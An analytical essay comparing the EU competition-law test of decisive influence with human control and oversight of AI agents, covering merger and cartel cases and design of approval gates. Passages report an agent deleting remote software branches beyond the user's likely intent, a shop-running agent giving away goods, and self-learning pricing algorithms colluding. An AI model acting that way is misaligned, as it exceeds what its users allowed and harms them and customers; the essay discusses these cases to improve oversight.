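# What the legal concept of decisive influence can teach about human control of AI agents

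## Control of companies and control of AI agents: the two questions

Competition authorities in the European Union use the test of decisive influence to determine who controls a company. They apply it when one business buys into another, looking beyond share ownership to who can settle the company's important decisions. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks through software tools with little human direction, raise a similar question. Even if someone owns the account an agent runs on and someone has permission to stop it, it can be unclear whether anyone controls what it does.

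In both fields, a person can hold every formal right over a thing without controlling it. A firm that wants to buy a rival without appearing to might find a second firm to sign the papers, supply the money and tell the second firm how to vote. The second firm then owns the shares and has all the rights that come with them. Under the European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), the official guidance on the EU's merger rules, the firm behind the purchase nonetheless has control, because the formal holder is only a vehicle. An AI counterpart appears in a 2016 briefing on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). In the briefing, Roff and Moyes considered a human who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness".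 They declined to call this control, even though the person formally has the last word.

### How merger law defines control

Competition lawyers call any entity that engages in economic activity an undertaking, whatever its legal form, so a listed company and a family partnership both count. A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually gives its holder a claim on the profits and a vote at the shareholders' meeting, but companies may issue shares with no votes or with extra ones. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, which typically appoints the senior managers and approves the budget.

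Control of a company tends to depend on voting rights. According to the European Commission, a buyer who acquires most of a company's capital but not most of its votes does not normally gain control. Officials can find that the shareholders who choose the board control the company, even if national law requires its governing bodies to decide in the company's own interest and its articles of association call for independent directors.

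Competition authorities review mergers before businesses combine because a merger can do lasting damage by leaving customers with fewer sellers to choose from. Most share purchases don't have this effect. A pension fund that buys two per cent of an airline, for example, does not change how the airline sets its fares. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation, therefore confines review to operations that bring a lasting change in the control of an undertaking, and with it in the structure of the market. It also sets turnover thresholds. Under the main one, the businesses involved must together turn over more than €5 billion a year worldwide, and at least two of them must each turn over more than €250 million within the EU.

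So the definition of control determines which deals the Commission reviews. According to Chambers' practitioner guide *Merger Control 2026* (2026), companies must notify a qualifying deal and wait for clearance before they carry it out, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they do not. It fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking over PT Portugal before notifying the deal, a sum the Court of Justice later cut to €115.5 million. Because of these fines, a buyer needs to know beforehand whether it is about to acquire control.

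Article 3(2) of the Council of the European Union's regulation defines control as "rights, contracts or any other means" which, alone or together and in view of both the facts and the law, "confer the possibility of exercising decisive influence on an undertaking". The article gives two examples, ownership or use of an undertaking's assets and rights over the composition, voting or decisions of its organs, but the list is open. A shareholder can acquire control without doing anything, for instance when a partner sells its shares and leaves the other one in charge.

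Decisive influence is the power to determine or block the strategic decisions that set a company's commercial course, typically those on its budget, business plan, major investments and senior management. Control requires only an effective possibility of exercising this influence, so officials need not show that anyone has used it or ever will.

In law, sole control means that one party has decisive influence alone, usually through a majority of the votes. Negative control is a form of sole control in which one shareholder cannot impose strategic decisions but is the only one able to veto them. Joint control exists where two or more parties can each block strategic decisions and so have to agree, as when two parent companies each own half of a venture. Control is de jure when it follows from legal rights and de facto when it follows from circumstances, as when a shareholder with a large minority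 stake can count on winning every vote because the small shareholders do not vote.

All this is current law. When the Commission was about to put new merger guidelines out for consultation in April 2026, the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said "We don't change the regulation", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026).

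### AI agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as an email account or a web browser. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) contrast it with systems that only answer questions or ask permission at each step. Their running example is an AI secretary that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents range from students to journalists, and she cannot tell all of them the same things.

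She has a few ways of overseeing it. She could approve each step, which engineers call keeping a human "in the loop". A point where the agent has to wait for her permission is called an approval gate. She could let it run and watch, ready to intervene, which puts her "on the loop". She could also read the logs afterwards, on Friday.

None of these suits her very well. If she approves every email, she loses most of the time she meant to save. If she watches the agent, her attention drifts, and odd behaviour starts to look normal once she has seen it often enough. If the agent gives an unpublished result to a journalist on Tuesday, a review on Friday comes too late. Baum and colleagues propose adding a further mode, anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, she sets down the rules and values it must work under and the conditions in which it must come back to her. After each run, she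 inspects what happened and revises them. They mean this to supplement approval and monitoring, since the conditions for coming back bring her in during the run. A human deputy would learn much of what she sets down from conversation and years in the job, but an agent has no such history, so she has to make it explicit.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard for judging such arrangements, "meaningful human control", came out of a debate about weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase to prominence from 2013 in a series of papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). Governments soon welcomed the phrase. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, as Abbink and colleagues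 explain, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means.

Control still has to be defined, and Liu and Xu find that no universally accepted definition exists. Talks on autonomous weapons have also gone slowly. On 18 November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree even to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, but the parties have yet to settle its legal force.

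Philosophers have developed the idea of meaningful human control further than diplomats have. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) first describes how a person in the loop can lack such control. The person may be able to influence only the least morally important parts of a process, or may have too little information or too few options to do anything useful. Even someone whose actions make a real causal difference may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. For its positive account, the paper draws on the free will literature, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The paper adapts this into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

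Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In Baum and colleagues' counterfactual version, a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different had the reason been different. They also adopt a distinction between near and distant reasons. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and merge without fault, but still hurry when its owner would rather arrive safely than quickly. It tracks the near reasons for each manoeuvre but not the distant reason that applies to the whole trip. The original account leaves open whose reasons should count, and which of those reasons.

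Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and operation understands what the system can do and is in a position to answer for it. A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard this can be to achieve. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian when the car did not brake in time and the operator did not intervene. Abbink and colleagues note that the court found only the operator liable, while the US transport safety board named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. Although the operator was in the car and was held liable, it is doubtful that this one person was in a position to answer for how the whole system worked.

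Neither condition describes power in the merger lawyer's sense. A good restaurant tracks its customers' reasons and would cook something else if they wanted it, but no competition lawyer would say that the customers control the restaurant. This example does not refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who call their conditions necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient. But it suggests that an agent can be responsive to people who have no power over it.

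### Goals, prevention and review

Later writers who define control itself disagree with one another and with merger law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this view, control is mainly about getting what one wants, and power over other things is only a means to that. Such power may not be enough, as when a farmer has a large harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

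They name four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way, which they call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. A reviewer who cannot read as fast as an agent writes would lack this capacity. The goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. Control also comes in degrees and at different levels, so people can lose control of a detail but keep control of what they care about.

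This definition and Article 3(2) give different answers. Under merger law, the majority shareholder of a company sliding into bankruptcy still controls it, because the shareholder's votes decide the budget and the board. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the shareholder has lost a good deal of control if every plan fails. Conversely, a shop that always gets its deliveries on time has control of them under this definition, because it reliably achieves its goal, even though it has no say in how the supplier runs its business. The definition suits the question of whether people will be all right in a world full of AI systems, which Chin and colleagues say need not involve direct control over the systems. Merger law deals with the narrower question of who can decide what a particular company does. For someone who has to answer for a particular agent, the equivalent question is often more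 pressing.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control happens before or during operation, at the operational level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid the next one. By these definitions, the research leader exercises control when she approves each email and oversight when she reads the logs on Friday. The rules she writes in advance would mostly count as control too, though Baum and colleagues call writing such rules oversight. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that some cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as part of a single controlled process or as an outside check on it.

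Manheim and Homewood base their distinction between control and oversight partly on research about company boards. They draw on a 2017 review by Cullen and Brennan, who found that writers on boards used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably, and who defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Cullen and Brennan also showed that a board cannot manage all three at once. Manheim and Homewood's work is the closest the AI literature comes to the subject of this report, but it conflicts with merger law. They exclude governance from control, while merger law's idea of control is very close to what they call oversight. Under merger law, a shareholder who chooses the board and approves the budget controls the company without taking part in its daily operations. A large part of the comparison is settling whether a person can control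 an AI agent in the same way, without taking part in its daily operations.

### Why the definition matters now

Demand for human control of AI has grown much faster than agreement on what it means. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, and Manheim and Homewood find the same reliance on oversight and control in American risk guidance and the OECD's AI principles. They warn that such texts may write vague or inconsistent meanings of these terms into law, and they complain that lawmakers have left standards bodies to work out what oversight requires. The problem extends to AI companies. Chin and colleagues record that Meta, Google DeepMind, NAVER and xAI all address loss of control in their safety policies, but people who write about loss of control often don't define control.

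A firm that must keep a human in the loop can hire someone to approve decisions as a formality, in a system whose designers never meant that person's judgement to change anything. Manheim and Homewood call the result a veneer. This is more tempting with agents, because they do more between human reviews, and a real review takes up more of the time they were supposed to save.

The opposite mistake is to declare someone in control so that there is someone to blame. Abbink and colleagues object to this on legal grounds. Many branches of law, including corporate law, treat control as a source of responsibility, but a court cannot declare that a person is in control merely because it wants to hold that person responsible. It needs an independent criterion. Merger law has one, and the Commission has applied it to actual deals since 1990, many of them with skilled lawyers arguing against it.

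No published work appears to compare control of companies with control of AI agents in full. The comparison here is therefore an argument drawn from the sources of both fields, and it has no legal standing in either. The European Commission cautions that control in merger cases may differ from control in the rules on taxation, air transport or the media, even though those rules also concern companies.

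## Influence that could be used and influence that was used

Merger law defines control by what a shareholder could do. Competition lawyers also use the phrase "decisive influence" in cartel cases, where the Commission has to decide which companies must pay for breaking the law. In these cases, a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's price fixing only if it actually exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary; having the power to do so is not enough. However, the courts have made actual influence far easier to prove than it sounds.

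The difference comes partly from timing. Officials who review a merger have to decide before the buyer has used its new votes, so they have no conduct to examine. Officials who punish a cartel usually start years after the first secret meeting and work from documents and confessions.

### When a possibility is effective

In merger law, the possibility of influence must be effective. The European Commission takes this requirement from Cementbouw, a 2006 judgment of the lower EU court, now the General Court. The case concerned CVK, a Dutch cooperative of eleven sand-lime brick producers. Three groups held CVK indirectly through the producers. Haniel and Cementbouw each had between 40 and 45%, and RAG had between 15 and 20%. Any two of them could outvote the third, so none could block a decision alone. On 9 August 1999, Haniel and Cementbouw bought RAG out, and each then held half. Neither could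 now appoint CVK's boards without the other's agreement, and the Commission found that they had acquired joint control.

Cementbouw replied that nothing had changed, because the three groups had already controlled CVK together. It relied on a pooling agreement, a draft of which had gone to the Dutch competition authority in February 1998. The judges rejected this argument because the companies did not conclude the agreement until 9 August 1999, and the draft gave nobody any power over CVK before then.

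The judges also confirmed that control exists whether or not it is used. The Commission had cited the closure of three of the brickworks as an example of joint control. The court said the finding of joint control would stand even if such examples proved nothing, because the power to veto board appointments was enough. It added that a business can run its own operations and still have no autonomy over its strategic decisions.

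### The Akzo Nobel presumption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits cartels, and the European Commission can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its turnover for joining one. An undertaking can include several companies in the same group. If it includes the parent, the limit on the fine depends on the whole group's turnover, and the Commission can collect from a richer company.

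Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, had a turnover of €13 billion in 2003. Between 1992 and 1998, some of its companies took part in a cartel in choline chloride, a B vitamin used mostly as an animal feed additive. The group's parent company did not take part, but the European Commission fined it €20.99 million jointly and severally with four companies below it, which meant the Commission could demand the whole sum from any of the five.

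The parent appealed and lost. The Court of Justice's reasoning in *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009) starts from the undertaking, an economic unit even if it consists of several companies in law. An undertaking that breaks the rules must answer for it, but only a legal person can pay a fine, so the Commission has to address its decision to particular companies within the unit. A parent belongs to the same unit as its subsidiary if the subsidiary does not decide independently how to behave on the market but carries out the parent's instructions in all material respects.

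A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can exercise decisive influence over it, which is all that merger law would require. Cartel law then presumes that the parent does exercise it, so the Commission has to prove only the shareholding. To escape liability, the parent must produce enough evidence to show that its subsidiary acts independently on the market.

The judges rejected Akzo Nobel's argument that the Commission should have to show more than ownership. The Court of Justice also held that all the economic, organisational and legal links between a parent and its subsidiary matter, and that no list of them can be complete. Behaviour on the market is only one sign of an economic unit. Akzo Nobel had argued that only commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as pricing and distribution, should count, so that a parent could clear itself by showing that it left these to the subsidiary.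 Under the Court's ruling, a parent that never discussed prices can still be liable because of how it ran the group.

The company complained that this amounted to strict liability, meaning liability without fault of one's own. The judges answered that the economic unit committed the infringement and the parent is part of that unit. This answer works only if the parent did belong to the unit, which the Commission had presumed. *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* (2018), a dissertation on the case law, makes the related criticism that the idea of a single economic entity cannot by itself determine which companies should be liable.

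Parents rarely rebut the presumption. The law firm Covington's *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement* (2018) calls rebuttal "in practice a very difficult exercise". A parent has to prove a negative about years of dealings inside its own group, and the ordinary business of owning a company, such as appointing directors and reading reports, creates links that count against it. The Commission defends this burden by arguing that the company holds all the information about its internal workings. Air Liquide, a French gas producer, won a case about its subsidiary Chemoxal, but on a procedural point. According to the law firm Soulier Avocats, the General Court faulted the Commission for dismissing Air Liquide's evidence without giving reasons, and did not decide whether the evidence was good enough.

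### Votes, declarations and evidence of use

Goldman Sachs tried to limit the presumption to parents that own all, or nearly all, of a subsidiary's capital. In July 2005 the bank became the indirect parent of Prysmian, an Italian power cable manufacturer that belonged to a cartel. It held Prysmian through investment funds, which owned all of the shares for 41 days, then about 91%, then about 84%, until the company floated on the Milan stock exchange in May 2007. The bank controlled every vote throughout this period, though it said that its interest in the funds was only about a third and that outside investors owned the rest.

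In *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a parent with all the votes in a subsidiary is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it, even without full ownership. Full ownership triggers the presumption because of the control it gives the parent, and a parent with all the votes has the same degree of control. Covington summarizes the reasoning as being that such a parent does not need to consider minority shareholders.

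The bank also failed to rebut the presumption. It said that Prysmian's managers had set commercial policy, but it had no specific emails or minutes to confirm this, and it complained that the General Court was demanding a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that nobody could supply. It pointed out that Prysmian's board had publicly declared the company independent. The judges needed concrete evidence because these declarations could not prove their own truth, though the Court of Justice noted that the General Court had never called them untrue.

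After the flotation, the funds' stake fell to about 46% and then to about 26%. The Commission could no longer presume decisive influence and had to prove that Goldman Sachs actually exercised it. It relied on many pieces of evidence, including the bank's power to appoint directors and propose the removal of an entire board, its employees' seats on Prysmian's strategic committee, and the monthly reports Prysmian sent it. Under the case law, no single item has to be sufficient if the whole body of evidence is consistent.

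Goldman Sachs objected that several of these items showed only an ability to influence Prysmian. The objection seems fair, since a parent can hold a power to remove directors without ever using it. But the judges accepted such powers as part of the evidence. The line between influence a parent could use and influence it did use is therefore less sharp in practice than in the doctrine.

### Liability without control

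The Spanish company Sumal bought two trucks from Mercedes Benz Trucks España between 1997 and 1999. In 2016 the Commission found that Daimler, the seller's German parent, had colluded on truck prices with fourteen other manufacturers. Sumal sued the Spanish subsidiary for €22,204.35. A court in Barcelona dismissed the claim because the Commission's decision had not named the subsidiary.

On appeal, the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice whether such a claim was possible. The Court's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) allowed it on two conditions. The victim must show that economic, organisational and legal links unite the parent and the subsidiary, and that there is a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement, for example that the subsidiary sold the same products whose prices the parent had fixed. The subsidiary may dispute that it belongs to the same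 undertaking, but it cannot contest an infringement that the Commission has already found.

The Spanish company had no power over Daimler. An academic commentary, *The Court of Justice's Sumal Judgment*, concludes that liability comes from membership of the economic unit, and that a parent's decisive influence matters only for showing that the unit exists. What the subsidiary knew about the cartel is irrelevant. The judges even ruled out national laws that make one company liable for another only if it controls the other. A finding of liability is therefore poor evidence that the liable company was in control.

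### Contractors and pricing algorithms

Competition law also covers people who act for a firm but aren't companies in its group. Employees work under a firm's direction, so they are part of the undertaking and the firm answers for what they do, according to the law firm Steptoe's *We're Not Together*. Outside contractors are treated differently. In VM Remonts, a Latvian case that the Court of Justice decided in 2016, a company was bidding for a public contract, and its legal advisers passed some of the work to a subcontractor. Without the company's knowledge, the subcontractor had also agreed to prepare bids for two rivals and used the company's bid to write them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors*.

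The judges held that a firm is not automatically liable for an independent contractor. It is liable if the contractor was in fact acting under its "direction or control", if it knew of the anti-competitive plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, doubts that the foreseeability test can work. The judges borrowed it from a case about a firm that had sat in cartel meetings and could guess what the others would do next. In *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, Sanchez-Graells argues that a client that attends no meetings has no basis for foreseeing such a plan.

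In June 2023 the Commission adopted new Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which cover pricing algorithms. They treat an algorithm like an employee, or a consultant under the firm's direction or control, so a firm cannot escape responsibility by saying that software chose the price. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that a firm may lawfully feed public data into such software. But competitors that put sensitive information into the same supplier's pricing tool could be colluding. Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) reports that the guidelines call the clearest cases "collusion by code" and also cover risks beyond those cases.

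The comparison with an employee is disputed for systems that learn. The commentary *Algorithmic Collusion* distinguishes two cases, following the competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In the "Predictable Agent" case, a firm programs an algorithm to signal a price rise and then adjust its price depending on whether rivals follow. The firm knows how the algorithm works, so the algorithm is a tool and its conduct is the firm's own. In the "Digital Eye" case, the firm gives a self-learning algorithm a goal, such as profit, and leaves it to find a strategy. The algorithm may learn to keep prices high alongside rivals' algorithms, although nobody intended or foresaw it.

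For the second case, *Algorithmic Collusion* concludes that the firm is unlikely to be responsible. The algorithm is too autonomous to count as a tool. It also does not resemble a commercial agent, whose conduct is attributed to the client only when the agent follows the client's instructions. The algorithm itself cannot be liable because it is not an undertaking in law. Customers then pay too much and nobody is held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

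The cases on parent companies give a reason to doubt this conclusion. The parent company in Akzo Nobel was held liable for a cartel it had not joined, and it could not have cleared itself just by showing that it left prices to others. A firm that chooses an algorithm, sets its goal and can switch it off has at least as much influence over it as a parent has over a subsidiary. The firm may be unable to follow the algorithm's reasoning, but that does not make the algorithm independent in the sense the judges meant.

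Deciding that the conduct belongs to the firm does not settle whether it was illegal, so part of the gap remains. Article 101 prohibits coordination, but firms may lawfully adapt to what their rivals do. *Algorithmic Collusion* cites the rule that an undertaking cannot take part in an illegal practice of which it is unaware. Two firms could therefore each be responsible for what their algorithms did and still have broken no rule. With self-learning systems, the missing element may be knowledge rather than control. Some regulators are looking for a way around this. According to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*, Mexico's competition authority was considering in May 2026 whether software providers could be liable for negligently failing to prevent collusion, without proof of intent.

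### Two standards for AI agents

People who deploy an AI agent need a design standard that tells them beforehand whether anyone could intervene effectively. If the agent does harm, others will need to know who must answer for it, which is a matter for a liability standard. Competition law suggests keeping the two standards separate.

The merger test is a good model for design. Suppose the supplier of the research leader's AI secretary has promised a setting that will hold back any message containing unpublished results, but has not delivered it. Like the CVK shareholders with their draft agreement, the research leader has no control from that source yet. Or suppose she has a stop button, but the agent can send a result to a journalist before she has read the first line. Her power to stop it then exists but is not effective. A working hold would be enough even if she never needed to use it.

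A court will enforce a shareholder's right to vote even if the shareholder has not voted for twenty years, but no one enforces a stop button, and one that has never been pressed may not work. A design standard for agents would therefore have to depart from merger law by requiring tests of the power to intervene.

Liability needs a different rule from design. A regulator that used the Akzo Nobel presumption as a design standard would pass a firm as soon as it acquired full rights over an agent, even if the firm had no way to stop the agent. If a court used the design standard to decide liability, a firm could reduce its liability by building less control, and could escape it by deploying an agent it was unable to stop.

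Competition law uses the term "decisive influence" in both merger review and cartel cases, but the Commission has to prove different things in each. A single definition would be simpler, and there is some authority for consistency. In Sumal, the Court of Justice insisted that "undertaking" must mean the same thing when the Commission imposes fines and when victims claim damages. But fines and damages both concern who pays for a past infringement, and merger review does not.

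### Who bears the blame

The main danger in presuming control is that people who had no control can be blamed. The case of the Tempe operator, who alone bore liability for the crash, comes close to this. Under a careless presumption, a firm could name a junior employee as the person in control of an agent, have that employee click "approve" all day, and blame the employee when something went wrong.

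The Akzo Nobel presumption does not support such an arrangement. It applies to a parent company that holds all the shares or votes, keeps the records that might rebut the presumption and can reorganise the subsidiary. The employee has none of these advantages. Like the Prysmian board's declarations of independence, the words "human reviewer" in a job description are not proof by themselves. A court would need concrete evidence of what the reviewer was able to do.

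A presumption can also be unfair to firms. A firm that rents an agent from a developer may be closer to the client in VM Remonts than to the parent company in Akzo Nobel. Sanchez-Graells argues that clients often lack the knowledge and staff to monitor work they have contracted out, and that this is often why they contracted it out. The objection is somewhat weaker for agents, because a firm can usually log what an agent does through its tools, which it could never do with a consultant's working day, but it still needs someone who can understand the logs.

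Defenders of a presumption can plausibly reply that it gives firms a reason to build real control. A firm that expects to be held liable for its agent's conduct will want to prevent the worst of it, and the Court of Justice counts preventing repeated infringements among the presumption's purposes. This argument fits the Akzo Nobel version badly, because a parent escapes liability only by showing that its subsidiary was independent. Evidence that it audited the subsidiary's prices and supervised its managers closely would count against it, so a parent that hoped to rebut the presumption would do better to keep its distance. Few parents succeed, so this probably tempts hardly anyone, but the temptation would be stronger if a regulator made the presumption for agents easier to rebut.

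A rejected proposal from VM Remonts avoids the problem. Melchior Wathelet, the Advocate General who advised the judges, wanted to presume that a client was liable for its contractor unless the client could show that it had taken precautions, including choosing the contractor carefully, defining its tasks clearly and monitoring its work. A client that discovered an infringement would also have had to distance itself publicly, prevent a repetition or report it. Under this rule, a client helps its own case by supervising more. A version for agents could let a firm rebut the presumption by showing that its approval gates worked and that it promptly shut down an agent that misbehaved.

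The judges did not adopt Wathelet's rule, and Sanchez-Graells thought it excessive for independent contractors, so it can serve only as a suggestion. Firms might also respond with paperwork, so the rule would have to come with the insistence on concrete evidence in Goldman Sachs. Neither the judges nor their critics offer data on whether either kind of presumption changes how firms behave.

Wathelet's rule could also reopen the responsibility gap, because a person harmed by a careful firm's agent may get nothing if the firm can rebut the presumption. One answer is to treat compensation and punishment differently. The firm would compensate the victim however careful it had been, but a regulator would fine it only if its controls were inadequate. This would depart from EU competition law, where the same undertaking is liable for both, but regulators would no longer have to pretend that a firm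 was in control to get a victim paid.

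## Which decisions a controller must hold

A tested power to intervene gives little control if it covers the wrong decisions. The research leader could have a working stop button and a say over the greeting in every email, and her AI secretary might still decide what to tell journalists. The same problem arises in companies, where staff make thousands of decisions a week and the people who control the company make very few. Merger law therefore counts only strategic decisions, and the Commission has set out in some detail which decisions those are.

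### Positive sole control

A party has positive sole control if it can determine a company's strategic decisions by itself, usually because it holds a majority of the votes. Chambers gives a typical case in which a company's board takes every key decision by simple majority and one shareholder has the right to appoint most of the directors. That shareholder needs nobody else's consent, although it may own much less than the whole company.

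A majority of the votes does not always give a shareholder positive control. If a company's statutes require three-quarters of the votes for strategic decisions, a shareholder with 60% can block these decisions but cannot pass them alone. Special rights can give positive control to a minority shareholder. The European Commission mentions preferential shares that let their holder appoint more than half of the board. It also mentions the general partner in a limited partnership, who manages the business and sets its policy, often without holding any shares.

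### The catalogue

The Commission's list of strategic decisions comes from its guidance on joint ventures, which are companies that two or more parents control together. In those cases, officials have to know which decisions each parent must be able to block. A party with positive sole control makes the same decisions alone.

The most important decisions are the appointment of senior managers and the budget. Senior managers decide whatever nobody above them has decided, so whoever appoints and dismisses them has some influence over everything else. The European Commission considers that even sharing the power to choose them usually gives decisive influence over commercial policy. The budget matters because it sets the framework for what the company does and, in particular, what it can invest.

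A business plan normally sets out a company's aims and the measures it will take to reach them. The right to approve such a plan can be enough by itself to confer control. But if the plan contains only general declarations, such as "growth in northern Europe", the right to approve it cannot confer control by itself, because a parent company decides very little by approving it.

Whether a right to approve investments gives parent companies control depends partly on the sum above which their approval is needed. If that sum is extremely high, the European Commission regards the right as closer to the ordinary protection that minority shareholders get for their money. The market also matters, because investment policy is usually important but in some markets has little to do with how companies compete.

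Other decisions count only in certain markets. The choice of technology can be strategic where a venture's business depends on it, and so can the choice of new product lines where companies compete through innovation. Officials assess a party's rights together, but a single right may confer control if it is important enough to the business in question. A right that has nothing to do with commercial policy, senior managers, the budget or the business plan cannot confer control, however often its holder uses it.

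### Control without running the business

The catalogue does not include day-to-day management. According to the European Commission, a parent can share control of a joint venture without taking part in its daily management, for instance because it joined as a long-term investor or for the sake of its brand, but it must keep a real possibility of contesting the other parent's decisions. A company can also shape daily operations without having control. A franchisor may prescribe a restaurant's recipes and uniforms, but officials do not normally find that it controls the restaurant, because the franchisee usually runs the business on its own account.

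The clearest case of autonomy combined with control is the full-function joint venture. When parents set up a new venture, EU merger review applies only if the venture will perform all the functions of an autonomous economic entity on a lasting basis. It needs its own managers for daily operations and enough money, staff and assets to carry on its business. It must also do more than one job for its parents, so a venture that only does their research or only sells their products does not qualify. If more than half of the venture's turnover comes from outsiders, the Commission typically takes this as a sign of autonomy. Below that level, officials check whether the venture treats its parents like any other customer and would sell to someone else who paid more.

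A full-function joint venture runs itself in almost every respect, but its parents still control it. The European Commission, following the Cementbouw judgment, requires the venture to have only operational autonomy. If the Commission also required autonomy over strategic decisions, no jointly controlled company could qualify.

The full-function joint venture suggests that an agent's autonomy and human control should be measured separately, not as two ends of one scale. An agent could carry out every step of its work alone and remain under human control, provided that people kept the decisions that determine its course. On this view, how often a person intervenes is a poor measure of who is in control.

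Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found a division of labour in coding sessions that resembles the one between a parent and its venture. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These averages treat all decisions as equally important, and the planning decisions that people left to Claude may have included the one that mattered most.

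### A catalogue for agents

Each item in the Commission's catalogue has a rough counterpart for agents, and regulators have arrived at some of these by themselves.

Choosing, retraining or replacing the model that runs an agent is the counterpart of appointing senior managers. Like a chief executive, the model makes any decision that nobody has made for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office, ordering the stock and setting the prices. The machine lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent in the role of "CEO", and the results in its office were much better. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

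Anthropic could replace the model and put another in charge of it, so by the catalogue's standard it held the most important power over the shop in its office. It did not always get good results, but a parent company also holds this power when it appoints a bad manager. The research leader holds less of it. She can choose and replace a model, but she probably cannot retrain it, and her supplier may update it without asking her, whereas a company rarely gets a new chief executive without being consulted.

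The counterpart to the budget is a set of limits on an agent's money, computing power and credentials (the passwords and permissions that let it into other systems). Credentials probably matter more than money for most agents. The AI secretary needs almost no money to do serious damage, but it can't leak an unpublished result without access to the folder that holds it. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), advises organisations to restrict agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data from the outset.

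Approving an agent's task and plan corresponds to approving a business plan, and the Commission's point about general declarations applies here because people tend to give agents short instructions. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

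This user had decided only the aim. A plan that named the branches, the test for "old" and where to delete them from would have given the user something to approve or refuse. Similarly, if the research leader approves "answer my correspondence sensibly", she has about as much influence as the parent company that approved growth in northern Europe.

Major investments resemble irreversible actions because both commit the controller to something hard to reverse. The controller therefore has to approve them beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, an agent may already have completed an action by the time monitoring identifies a concern, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people to be able to reverse a high-risk system's output and stop the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues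 think it naive to assume that this is feasible for agents, because some actions leave no safe state to return to.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority therefore recommends requiring approval for actions that are irreversible or have high stakes, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. The audits are meant to address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The threshold for approval is hard to set. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent places orders of around €500, and the firm requires approval only above €1 million. The rule may protect the firm from a ruinous order, but it gives the approver no say in what the agent usually buys. By the Commission's reasoning, the approver is protecting an investment and does not control the agent's purchasing. But a very low threshold can cause approval fatigue.

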